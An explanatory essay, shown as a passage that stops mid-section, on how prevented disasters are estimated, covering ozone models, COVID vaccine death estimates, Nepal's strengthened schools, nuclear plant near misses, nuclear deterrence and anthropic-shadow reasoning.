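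Sales may also be a poor measure of a drug's worth, because doctors choose drugs but don't pay for them. Before the law passed, a former medical director of a drug company told the Senate that good promotion could make a worthless product look like a wonder drug for long enough to be profitable. If that is true, Peltzman's method could overvalue the drugs that the amendments kept off the market. But Peltzman reached the same conclusion when he checked his results against expert assessments of drugs, so this objection probably doesn't overturn it.

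A more serious limitation is that the 5% to 10% figure leaves out safety. Peltzman addressed this in a longer study. According to Reason, he considered the benefit of two years of extra testing that would prevent a disaster like thalidomide. Such disasters are too rare for their frequency to be estimated reliably. Someone who expects one every ten years will value the extra testing ten times as highly as someone who expects one every century.

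Critics of the FDA have also looked for evidence within the United States. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that the agency does more harm than good. It compares approved uses of drugs with off-label uses, in which doctors prescribe an approved drug for a condition the FDA has not assessed it for. This comparison is a useful test of the requirement to prove effectiveness, but it provides little evidence about safety testing, because off-label drugs have already passed a safety review. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. That is good evidence that delay can do great harm in a pandemic, though few drugs are needed so urgently by so many people.

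Peltzman could be right about the 1962 amendments even if Kelsey was right about thalidomide. Kelsey kept the drug off the US market under the earlier law, which already let the FDA reject a drug whose maker had not shown it to be safe. Her success is therefore no evidence that companies should also have to prove effectiveness. Thalidomide is a better argument for the new controls on testing, since some of the American babies it harmed were exposed through samples that the company had given to doctors with little supervision.

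## Models of the disaster that did not happen

Scientists have had to use simulations to study what the Montreal Protocol prevented, because all countries share the same ozone layer and comparing them can't show the treaty's effect. Under this 1987 treaty, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The simulations model a world that kept using these gases.

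A modelled counterfactual starts with a mechanism, which is a set of equations for how the harm comes about. The modellers first run the equations with the precaution in place and check that the results match what people observed. They then run them again without the precaution and leave everything else alone. The estimate of the prevented harm is the difference:

prevented harm = harm in the run without the measure − harm in the run with it

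Observations can test only one of these runs. The other depends on whether the equations still hold in conditions nobody has seen, and on an assumption about what people would have done.

### The world avoided

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy this ozone. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Sunlight there breaks them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 scientists discovered the ozone hole, a severe seasonal thinning over Antarctica.

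*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting gases and their production grew by 3% a year. In that world, 17% of global ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar losses last all year instead of one season. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and Americans live.

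In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stays constant until about 2053, then collapses to almost nothing by 2058. A stronger upward flow of air gradually cools the region until it is cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Someone who measured ozone only there would have had decades of reassuring readings before the collapse. Extending the trend would have missed the temperature threshold, which a model of the mechanism can reveal.

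The later figures depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. At 3% a year, production in 2065 would be twelve times as high as in 1980. Even without the Montreal Protocol, governments would probably have restricted the gases eventually, after more damage, as people sunburned faster every decade. The 67% is therefore a better estimate of the harm prevented by controls of any kind than of the harm prevented by this treaty. The 17% for 2020 is more plausible as an estimate for the treaty, because it depends on only about three decades of further inaction after 1987.

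### Checking the ozone model

The chemistry in the simulation has a lot of independent support. Chemists can measure in a laboratory how chlorine reacts with ozone, and the Antarctic hole shows these reactions working on a huge scale. The treaty provided another test, because if the chemistry is right, ozone should recover as the gases decline.

A rise in Antarctic ozone would not be enough to confirm this, because ozone also varies with the weather and with greenhouse gases. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined how ozone had changed at each height in each month of the year, and treated September as the key month to search for recovery. A mild year might raise total ozone, but it is less likely to raise it at the heights and in the months that the chemistry predicts.

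*Detection and attribution in stratospheric ozone recovery* explains that the method separates the effects of ozone-depleting gases and greenhouse gases from the climate's natural variability. The observed pattern came mostly from the decline in ozone-depleting gases, and the researchers could reject natural variability as the sole explanation with 95% confidence. Scientists had seen signs of recovery before, but MIT News describes this study as the first to show with high statistical confidence that the recovery is due mainly to the reduction in these gases.

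The 95% refers to how unlikely the pattern would be if only natural variability were at work, not to the share of the recovery that the treaty caused. The study confirms that ozone responds to the gases as expected, but it doesn't show how much of these gases industry would have produced without the treaty. It also can't confirm the collapse over the tropics, which would require far more chlorine than the atmosphere has ever held.

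Ozone models also make forecasts that could turn out to be wrong. IIR, an intergovernmental refrigeration organisation, cites a 2023 report by the treaty's scientific panel, which expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if the rules stay in place. In the simulation of the world avoided, two thirds of the world's ozone would be missing in the mid-2060s, while in the real world even the Antarctic should have nearly recovered by then. If the gases kept falling but ozone did not recover on roughly this schedule, scientists would have to reconsider the model.

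### Deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccines

Models of an epidemic have to predict human behavior as well as biology. Trials showed that COVID-19 vaccines protect the people who receive them. To estimate how many deaths vaccination prevented worldwide, researchers also need to know how many people would have caught the disease without it.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) modelled 185 countries and territories, not including China. In the model, susceptible people become infected, then recover or die, and those who recover can become susceptible again. The model accounts for age, hospital capacity, the types of vaccine each country used and the more dangerous delta variant.

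The researchers didn't know how fast the virus would have spread in each country without any immunity, so they adjusted the transmission rate over time until the model produced about the right number of deaths. They then ran the model again with the same transmission rates but no vaccines. In a third run, vaccines protected only the people who received them and did not slow the spread, which let the researchers separate direct from indirect protection.

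The researchers estimated deaths averted twice, because official counts miss many deaths. The first estimate used reported COVID-19 deaths, and the second used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. In low-income countries, switching to excess deaths raised the estimate from about 20,000 to 180,000. Many of those countries don't register deaths reliably, so the researchers had to take their excess deaths from another model, built by *The Economist*.

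Three years later, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues published a much lower estimate for a much longer period, as HealthDay (2025) reports.

| | Watson and colleagues, reported deaths | Watson and colleagues, excess deaths | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | December 2020 to December 2021 | Start of vaccination to October 2024 |
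| Deaths averted | 14.4 million | 19.8 million | Just over 2.5 million |
| Range given | 13.7 to 15.9 million | 19.1 to 20.4 million | 1.4 to 4.0 million |
| Doses per death averted | About 385 | About 280 | 5,400 |

The three ranges do not overlap. Each range from Watson and colleagues reflects uncertainty about quantities in their model, such as transmission and vaccine efficacy, but not the possibility that they used the wrong death counts or that people would have behaved differently without vaccines. A narrow range can therefore make a modelled counterfactual look much more certain than it is.

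The longer period makes the disagreement larger, because it includes the first year. It explains some of the difference per dose, because many later doses went to people who already had some immunity. But even if all 2.5 million averted deaths had fallen in the first year, that would be about one death averted for every 2,200 doses given in the countries Watson and colleagues studied, compared with their estimate of one per 280.

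### A world without vaccines in which nobody reacts

Watson and colleagues used excess deaths to estimate that 31.4 million people would have died of COVID-19 in the year after vaccination began if there had been no vaccines. Their figures imply about 6.4 million deaths in the roughly one year before vaccination. So in the model without vaccines, the death toll in the pandemic's second year is about five times that of the first.

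Delta explains part of this rise, but so does the decision to keep transmission rates the same with and without vaccines. Suppose a government lifted its restrictions in July 2021 because most adults had received a vaccine. People mixed more, so the model's estimate of transmission rises from July. The run without vaccines keeps that higher rate, as if the government had lifted its restrictions on a population with no protection. The calculation therefore estimates what would have happened if every dose had secretly been a placebo and nobody had changed their behaviour as deaths rose.

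Watson and colleagues say they did not try to adjust for this, because it is so hard to predict how governments and the public would have reacted. The effect shows up in their regional estimates of 53 deaths averted per 10,000 doses in Europe and only 35 in the Western Pacific, although the two regions had similar vaccines. The difference arises because places such as New Zealand kept the virus out. In the model, they would have continued to do so without vaccines, so vaccination appears to have saved few lives there.

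In a more realistic world without vaccines, many governments would have kept or restored their restrictions, and frightened people would have stayed at home. Fewer people would have died than in the model, so vaccines would be credited with saving fewer lives, but also with ending lockdowns. The model could also underestimate the lives saved, because it doesn't account for the possibility that the virus might have evolved into something worse with more infections.

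The model reproduces the deaths that occurred, but this provides little assurance about the run without vaccines, because the researchers chose the transmission rates to make the deaths match. A different choice of rates could hide many mistakes elsewhere in the model. Even so, they couldn't reproduce recent waves of excess deaths in Iraq and Sudan, because the model ran out of people to infect. They suggest several possible reasons, including excess-death figures that were too high and infections that were deadlier in poor countries than they had assumed. The recovery of ozone supported the chemistry, but no later observation can settle whether the run without vaccines is right, since nobody can now give the virus to a world that has never been exposed to it.

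### Where an eightfold gap could come from

For people who received the vaccine before catching the virus, a rough calculation of the deaths directly averted is:

deaths averted = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × share of infections that kill × vaccine effectiveness against death

Because the terms multiply, moderate disagreements can add up to a large one. Take a million older people. If half would have caught the virus, 2% of infections kill, and the vaccine is 90% effective, it saves 9,000 of them. If the three figures are instead 30%, 1% and 70%, it saves 2,100. (These numbers are only illustrations and come from neither study.)

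Vaccine effectiveness is unlikely to be the main source of the gap. It can't exceed 100%, so it could explain an eightfold gap by itself only if the lower estimate were based on a vaccine less than 13% effective. Protection also fades with time, but this matters less in an estimate that covers only one year, and Watson and colleagues allowed for delta's effect on vaccine efficacy.

Indirect protection can't account for most of the gap either. Watson and colleagues attribute 79% of the deaths averted to direct protection, so without the indirect effect their estimate would still be about 15.5 million. If the lower estimate ignored indirect protection altogether and assumed that vaccines were 60% effective where the higher one assumed 90%, these differences would together explain a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about four would have to come from different assumptions about infection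 fatality (the share of infections that kill) and the number of infections without vaccines.

The 31.4 million deaths in the model run without vaccines are about one for every 200 people in the countries studied. If one infection in 100 kills, half the population would have to catch the virus during the year to produce that many deaths. If one in 400 kills, everyone would have to catch it about twice, which is hard to believe. Someone who thinks COVID-19 was that mild must therefore think the estimate of 19.8 million deaths averted is far too high. Watson and colleagues found in their tests that a higher infection fatality rate increased the number of deaths averted. They had assumed the same relationship between age and fatality in every country.

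The lower estimate is also open to doubt. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign*, which used reported deaths and a different model, found that vaccines had averted more than 1.5 million deaths in 12 countries by mid-November 2021. If that is right, a global total of 2.5 million leaves fewer than 1 million averted deaths for all other countries in that period and the whole world over the next three years combined. But the 12-country figure also comes from modelling what would have happened without vaccines, so it could be too high for some of the same reasons as the higher estimate.

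The lower estimate has not replaced the higher one. Monica Gandhi, who wrote the editorial that accompanied the lower estimate, says in EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* that it shows a substantial benefit, and she treats 2.5 million as the likely figure. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026), which Watson also co-wrote, still cites 14 to 20 million and uses the earlier model's results to calculate the economic return on the vaccines. It keeps the assumption that behaviour would have been the same without vaccines, though it lists its reliance on previous analyses as a limitation.

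Researchers on both sides agree that vaccines saved more than a million lives, and in the lower estimate, people aged 60 and over received 90% of the benefit. The estimate of 19.8 million lives saved in the first year is probably too high, because people would have reacted to so many deaths, and the estimate of 2.5 million over nearly four years seems too low. The models don't support treating either figure as a count of people saved.

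### Retrofitted schools in Nepal

Engineers have a simpler problem than epidemiologists, because buildings don't react to news of a disaster as people do. *Learning From Success, Not Catastrophe* (2022) uses this to estimate "probabilistic lives saved", the average number of deaths that a precaution would prevent, allowing for chance. Its main example is a programme that began strengthening Nepal's schools in 1997. By the time a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck in April 2015, the programme had strengthened 300 schools, 160 of them in the Kathmandu Valley. None of the 300 collapsed or needed major repairs.

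According to *Shedding light on avoided disasters*, a broader disaster can hide such successes, as it did in Nepal. The paper's other example is a cyclone evacuation in India. It concludes that we should judge a precaution by the range of things that could have happened.

For each school, the expected number of deaths is:

expected deaths = people inside × chance that the building collapses × share of occupants killed in a collapse

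The researchers added this up over all the schools, with and without the strengthening, and took the difference between the two totals. They had records of 5,029 school buildings in the valley, including 70 of the strengthened ones, which held an average of 134 people on a school day. They assumed that a collapse kills 20% of the people inside, on the advice of Nepal's National Society for Earthquake Technology, which led the programme.

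The chance of collapse comes from a fragility curve, which relates damage to the strength of the shaking:

chance of collapse = Φ(ln(shaking / median) / β)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the median is the shaking at which half the buildings of a given type collapse, and β describes how much buildings of that type vary. Engineers measure shaking by peak ground acceleration, as a fraction of gravity (g). The median is 0.55 g for ordinary masonry schools (β = 0.76), 1.13 g for ordinary concrete ones (β = 0.84) and 1.133 g for strengthened ones (β = 0.452).

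The study uses the shaking at each school's location. A simplified version, with equal shaking everywhere and 134 people in each of the 70 schools, shows how the calculation works:

| Peak shaking | Chance of collapse: ordinary masonry | Chance of collapse: ordinary concrete | Chance of collapse: strengthened | Lives saved if all 70 had been masonry | Lives saved if all 70 had been concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
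| 0.1 g | 1.2% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% | 23 | 4 |
| 0.2 g | 9.2% | 2.0% | Under 0.01% | 172 | 37 |
| 0.5 g | 45% | 17% | 3.5% | 778 | 245 |

The estimated number of lives saved varies more than thirtyfold with the strength of the shaking alone. It is also proportional to the assumed death rate in collapsed buildings, so every estimate would halve if collapses killed 10% of occupants rather than 20%.

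These are averages, and a single earthquake could turn out differently. At 0.2 g, we would expect about six of the 70 masonry schools to collapse without strengthening, but chance could easily make it two or eleven, causing between about 50 and 300 deaths. The researchers therefore simulated the collapses 10,000 times to get the whole distribution. If one careless builder had worked on many of the schools, those schools would tend to fail together, and the real spread would be wider.

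### Lives saved on a Saturday

The earthquake struck on a Saturday, when Nepal's schools were closed, so strengthening the buildings could have saved few pupils that day. The study nevertheless uses the number of people in school on an ordinary school day, for both the real and the imagined buildings. Its "lives saved during the Gorkha earthquake" are therefore lives the programme would have saved if the earthquake had struck during lessons.

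This is reasonable for judging the decision to strengthen the schools, since nobody in 1997 could have known on which day of the week an earthquake would strike. But by the same reasoning, the estimate should also include nights, weekends and holidays. If pupils are in class for six hours on six days a week, a school is full for about a fifth of the time. For an earthquake at a random hour, the 172 lives in the table would fall to about 37, even before allowing for holidays.

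The researchers took the fragility curve for strengthened schools from a study of stone buildings with one type of reinforcement, and they say it may not represent the other methods or the varying workmanship in Nepal. Its median is almost identical to that of the curve for ordinary concrete schools. The two curves cross in very violent shaking, at about 1.14 g, and above that level strengthening a concrete school appears to make it more likely to collapse. This is probably an accident of combining curves from different studies and has little effect at the shaking levels in the table, but it shows that a model can produce a harm or benefit no one has observed.

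The model can't show that strengthening works, because the curves the researchers put into it already assume that it does. The schools themselves provide better evidence. If strengthening had done nothing and all 160 schools in the valley were masonry, the chance that none would collapse at 0.2 g of shaking was about one in five million. If they were all concrete, it was about 4%. But at 0.1 g, the chance was about 13% even for masonry schools. The intact schools are therefore strong evidence for the programme only if the ground shook hard enough to threaten them, which seismologists can measure.

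The study also applies the method to future earthquakes. It combines the fragility curves with estimates of how often shaking of each strength will occur, and calculates how many lives strengthening all the valley's schools would save in an average year. For example, if shaking of 0.2 g occurred once every 50 years, always during lessons, strengthening the 70 masonry schools would save an average of 3.4 lives a year. The study suggests that donors could use such figures to monitor progress before a disaster strikes. Officials would then get some credit for strengthening schools, but unless someone inspected the work, a badly strengthened school would count as much as a well strengthened one.

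## Near misses and the record of no nuclear war

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but didn't. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can provide data where disasters are rare. American commercial nuclear plants, for example, have had one accident with severe core damage in the past half century, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and nobody can calculate a trend from one accident. But reviewers read 100 to 200 reports of smaller failures a year, and some of those failures were the first steps toward an accident.

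### How a near miss gets a number

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses U.S. nuclear power plants, set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), reviewers first discard about 85% of the plants' reports as unimportant. For the rest, an analyst starts with a computer model of the plant, which contains the probability that each pump, valve, generator or operator will fail when needed.

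The analyst treats everything that failed in the event as failed, but gives everything that worked its usual chance of failure, because it might not have worked. The analyst also allows for repairs the crew could have made in time. The model then gives the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged given the failures that occurred. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

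In February 1996 a storm cut off outside power to the second reactor at the Catawba nuclear plant in South Carolina. Both emergency diesel generators started, but the breaker connecting one of them to the plant failed to close. One of the two essential circuits had no power until operators closed the breaker two hours and 25 minutes later. The NRC estimates that the probability of core damage, given these events, was 2 in 1,000.

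A much simplified calculation shows where such a figure could come from. Suppose the other generator had a 5% chance of failing during those hours, and the operators had a 4% chance of not restoring power in time if it did. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, or 2 in 1,000. (These inputs are invented, and the real model combines a great many such sequences.)

Sometimes inspectors find a fault that has caused no trouble yet. The NRC then calculates how much the fault increased the risk while it lasted:

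increase in probability = (yearly risk with the fault − usual yearly risk) × years the fault lasted

If a broken pump raises the yearly risk from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000 and nobody notices for three months, it adds 45 in a million to the risk over that period. Most precursors are less serious. The NRC's list for 2024 includes an oil leak from a failed gasket on a diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant, which it rated between one and ten in a million.

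### What the precursors add up to

Adding the conditional probabilities of a set of events gives the number of accidents we would expect from them. The NRC's list of significant precursors gives these totals:

| Period | Significant precursors | Accidents expected from them | Accidents with core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–79 | 33 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1980–89 | 12 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1990–99 | 3 | 0.01 | 0 |
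| 2000 to July 2024 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 |

The NRC leaves Three Mile Island off the list because it was an accident rather than a near miss. Its figures for the 1970s add up to about one expected accident, and one occurred. This modestly supports the method, though two events account for nearly three quarters of the total. At Browns Ferry in 1975, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire that disabled all the emergency core cooling for one reactor, and the NRC puts the chance of core damage there at 40%. At Rancho Seco in 1978, a steam generator boiled dry because faulty instruments led operators to think it still had enough water, and the NRC puts the chance of core damage there at 30%.

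After 1979, the precursors provide much more information than the absence of accidents. By the rule of three, a record with no accidents is compatible with an average of up to three over the same period. The significant precursors imply an average of about 0.06, fifty times lower, though smaller precursors would add somewhat to this. The number of significant precursors also fell from twelve in the 1980s to three in the 1990s, a drop that chance alone would produce only about one time in fifty.

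Precursors can also show how an accident might happen. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The NRC puts the chance that this would lead to core damage at only 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

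### Weaknesses of the method

The calculation's accuracy depends on the model of the plant, and no model includes a sequence of failures that nobody has thought of. Most of the NRC's models still don't include fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately. This gap is uncomfortable because the worst event on the list was a fire. The NRC added earthquakes to its models in 2017 and high winds by 2020.

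The analyst also has to choose which facts to hold fixed. In September 1979, during Hurricane David, the St. Lucie plant in Florida lost outside power and one diesel generator failed to start. The reactor was shut down at the time, which makes an accident less likely, but the NRC assumed a 75% chance that the same thing could have happened with the reactor running. It put the probability of an accident at 3 in 1,000, which is an estimate of how close the plant might come on another day. Holding the shutdown fixed is equally valid if the aim is to estimate how close the plant came that day, and would presumably have given a much lower figure.

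The record of near misses is incomplete too. Plants don't usually have to report the failure of one part of a system that has a working duplicate. When analysts look for faults that overlapped, they go back no more than a year, and they don't redo a finished analysis if a later report reveals another fault.

### Proof of danger or proof of resilience

The Catawba event shows that a storm and a faulty breaker could remove much of the plant's power supply, and that the plant could lose that much without harm. Experiments suggest that people who hear about a near miss usually give too much weight to the fact that no harm occurred.

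In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

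In a second set of experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same probability of failure, but one group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. People in that group felt safer and were more willing to drive.

A record without disaster can justify some reassurance. Suppose that half the houses in a town are sturdy, with a 1% chance of serious damage in each storm, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. An owner who doesn't know which kind they have faces a 10.5% risk in the next storm. After three storms without damage, the house is more likely to be sturdy, and the risk falls to about 7.6%, which is hardly enough of a drop to justify cancelling the insurance. The rover's drivers had less reason to be reassured, because they already had the failure data, unless they suspected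 that the data were wrong.

A near miss can make people take fewer or more precautions, depending on how it is described. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied near misses, or good outcomes that depended on chance, using scenarios about a hurricane approaching a home, a cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm. When an earlier near miss looked like a disaster that did not occur, participants took fewer precautions than people who had read about no near miss. When the description made clear that a disaster had almost happened, this effect disappeared and people became more willing to protect themselves. The pattern was the same among people with different amounts of experience of the hazards.

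AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, calls the first kind "resilient near misses". It argues that most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens, and that safety professionals are almost the only people who treat them as warnings before then.

NASA's managers made the mistake of treating safe returns as evidence that foam strikes were not dangerous. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The accident investigation found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 launches with usable pictures. Foam strikes had worried engineers at first, but as shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between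 flights.

The shuttle's safe returns justified only limited confidence that losing foam was harmless. Foam had come off on at least 60 earlier flights, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the chance that losing foam would destroy the shuttle. The piece that hit *Columbia* came from a ramp on the tank, and investigators knew of only six earlier flights on which that ramp had lost foam, including one three months earlier when the foam struck a booster rocket. Six harmless cases are compatible with a risk as high as 39% each time.

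It would have been more useful to ask what the foam could do if it hit the wing. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel, and it punched a hole about 40 centimetres across. NASA could have done this test before 2003, but each safe landing made it seem less necessary.

### The absence of nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Many people credit deterrence, the threat of retaliation severe enough to discourage an attack. These 81 years without a nuclear attack would also be unsurprising if no nuclear power had wanted to attack another, or if the danger was real and the world was lucky.

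The record rules out only high levels of risk. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% each year, the chance of 81 years without one would be 44%. At 2% a year, it would be about 20%. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 3.7% a year, assuming the risk was constant, though it surely varied. There is also no comparison group in which the same countries had no nuclear weapons.

It is also unclear which harm deterrence is supposed to have prevented. If nobody had built nuclear weapons, there could have been no nuclear war. To claim a benefit over that world, supporters of deterrence have to argue that it prevented a large conventional war, such as a third world war in Europe. A more modest claim is that once one side had nuclear weapons, the other side was safer with its own. That claim requires a comparison with a world where only one side had them, so evidence for one claim may not support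 the other.

### Which crises count as successes

Political scientists have tried to get around the lack of a comparison group by studying crises, which are more common than wars. In 1984 Paul Huth and Bruce Russett published a study of 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one country threatened another and a third country tried to protect the target. They judged that deterrence succeeded in 31 of them, or 57%. Whether the defender had nuclear weapons seemed to make little difference, although this is a weak test because in most cases the defender had none.

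Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined the 54 cases in 1990 and accepted only about ten as genuine attempts at deterrence. They wanted evidence that the supposed attacker intended to attack and that the defender was trying to prevent it, and they thought this evidence was missing in most cases. If a country never planned to invade, threats can't be credited with stopping it.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that in 20 of the 31 successes, the attacker had been bluffing. Removing them leaves 11 successes and 23 failures, so the success rate falls from 57% to 32%. (The 20 is only an illustration.)

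Huth and Russett replied that Lebow and Stein's standard was too strict. A government may seriously consider an attack without deciding on one, and if a threat deters it at that stage, historians will find no order to invade. Requiring proof of a firm intention therefore excludes many of the best successes but keeps the failures, because the attack itself proves the intention. Lebow and Stein's standard probably counts too few successes, and Huth and Russett's probably counts too many.

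Archives can help with individual cases, but these scholars drew opposite conclusions from much the same history. Leaders rarely admit that a threat frightened them, and a leader who backs down can always deny having intended to attack. Crises are also an unrepresentative sample, because they begin after the threat of retaliation has failed to stop a rival from making demands. If deterrence works mostly by preventing crises, a list of crises will miss its main effect.

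### A false alarm in 1979

Nuclear war could also start by mistake. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning system, and screens at several American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes took off, but officers checked the data coming directly from satellites and radars, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

The incident can support optimism, because the system had an independent check that worked quickly, or pessimism, because practice data should never have reached those screens. It also helped that the day was fairly quiet. In a crisis, officers who half expected an attack might have interpreted an ambiguous radar signal differently.

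The NRC's method would treat the false warning as a fact and ask how likely the remaining barriers were to fail:

yearly risk = serious false alarms per year × chance that the checks fail × chance that leaders then launch

Suppose there is one serious false alarm a year. If the checks fail 1% of the time and leaders would launch in 10% of those cases, the yearly risk is 0.1%, and the chance of 60 years without a war by false alarm is 94%. If the figures are 10% and 50%, the yearly risk is 5%, and the chance of 60 years without such a war is only about 5%. Sixty years without one is therefore fairly strong evidence against the second estimate, but we can't use it to tell a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

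Engineers can use monthly tests to narrow such a range for a diesel generator. Nobody has comparable data on what presidents do when a warning seems genuine. Near misses in nuclear weapons systems therefore help identify faults, such as live screens that accept training data, but they don't give us a reliable probability of war.

### The anthropic shadow

A more fundamental objection to relying on a record of survival is that nobody would be here to count a catastrophe that had killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record therefore makes such catastrophes look rarer than they are. The paper mainly concerns natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

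In their example, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. Counting the 500 planets with no eruption, 550 planets still have people, and only 50 of these, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is one in two, so the survivors' records understate it by a factor of 5.5.

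The historical record underestimates the frequency of deadlier catastrophes by a larger factor. If an eruption always killed everyone, no one alive on any planet would find one in the record, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events certain to cause extinction. They suggest using other evidence where possible, such as astronomers' counts of objects that might hit Earth.

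In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already applied this reasoning to cosmic disasters that would destroy whole planets. To avoid bias from our own survival, they used when Earth formed as evidence. If such disasters were frequent, observers would usually find themselves on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that the disasters are rare.

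### Why survival may still be evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the factor of 5.5 is correct but is the answer to the wrong question. We get that factor by assuming we know how common eruptions are and working out what survivors will find in their records, whereas survivors need to use their records to work out how common eruptions are.

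Suppose we have lived through eleven periods of a million years each and found signs of one eruption. As before, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Our record suggests that the chance of an eruption is one in eleven per period, and we want to compare that theory with the theory that the chance is one in two.

| Chance of an eruption per period | Chance of surviving all 11 periods | Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | Chance of both |
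|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.14% | 39% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 11 | 39% | 10% | 3.9% |

The record in the third column alone favours frequent eruptions by about 4 to 1, an effect called the anthropic shadow. But our survival was far more likely if eruptions are rare, and the second column favours that theory by about 280 to 1. Together, the two columns favour the rarer rate, one in eleven, by about 72 to 1. Thomas shows that, in general, the two effects cancel, and the observed frequency over a long history is a good guide to the true one.

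Of the 1,000 planets, only one or two would still have people after eleven periods at one chance in two. Their records would badly mislead those people, but we are much more likely to be on one of the many surviving planets where eruptions are rare.

Thomas argues that our survival can count as evidence even though we could not have observed anything else. Imagine a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. She could have observed our extinction, so our survival is clearly evidence for her. We know the same facts about Earth as she does, and it is hard to see why those facts should be evidence of low risk for her but not for us.

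He also discusses the usual comparison with a fishing net. If a net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, we can't infer whether the pond contains small ones. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. Our existence resembles the second net because it depends on how dangerous the past was.

The argument depends on an assumption that Thomas admits is controversial. He thinks that a person who knows the chance of an event should assign it that probability, even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. Some philosophers think we should instead reason as if we didn't yet know which person we were, and that learning this can change the probabilities. Thomas replies that nobody should need a theory of their own existence to estimate the bias of a coin, which seems right.

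*Against Anthropic Shadow* also denies that we should correct for the effect, though its author claims to be extremely uncertain. *Anthropically Blind* argues that the correction is inconsistent, because a person deciding in advance how to interpret their own survival would not choose to make it. A comment on that post points out that this argument is hard to apply to the Cold War, since people born later could not have made such a decision in advance.

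The dispute makes little difference for nuclear war. In the formula that Ćirković and colleagues use, the correction factor is at most one divided by the chance that humanity survives the event, and a nuclear war would probably leave some people alive to record it. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving, the correction would raise the estimated risk by at most 11%. That is small given that the same record is compatible with yearly risks as different as 0.1% and 2%.

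## Files of foiled attacks

Security agencies sometimes claim to have stopped a particular attack by particular people. This is easier to check than the claim that deterrence has prevented nuclear war, because a foiled bomb plot can leave behind emails, chemicals and confessions. Someone with access to the files can find out what each source of information contributed and when. In 2013 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, said its surveillance had helped to disrupt dozens of terrorist plots, and an independent board then read the files.

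### How 54 cases became 54 foiled attacks

In June 2013 the *Guardian* began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. They revealed two programmes, each known by the section of law it relied on. Under Section 215, the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls, which showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Under Section 702, it collected the contents of emails and calls of selected foreigners outside the United States.

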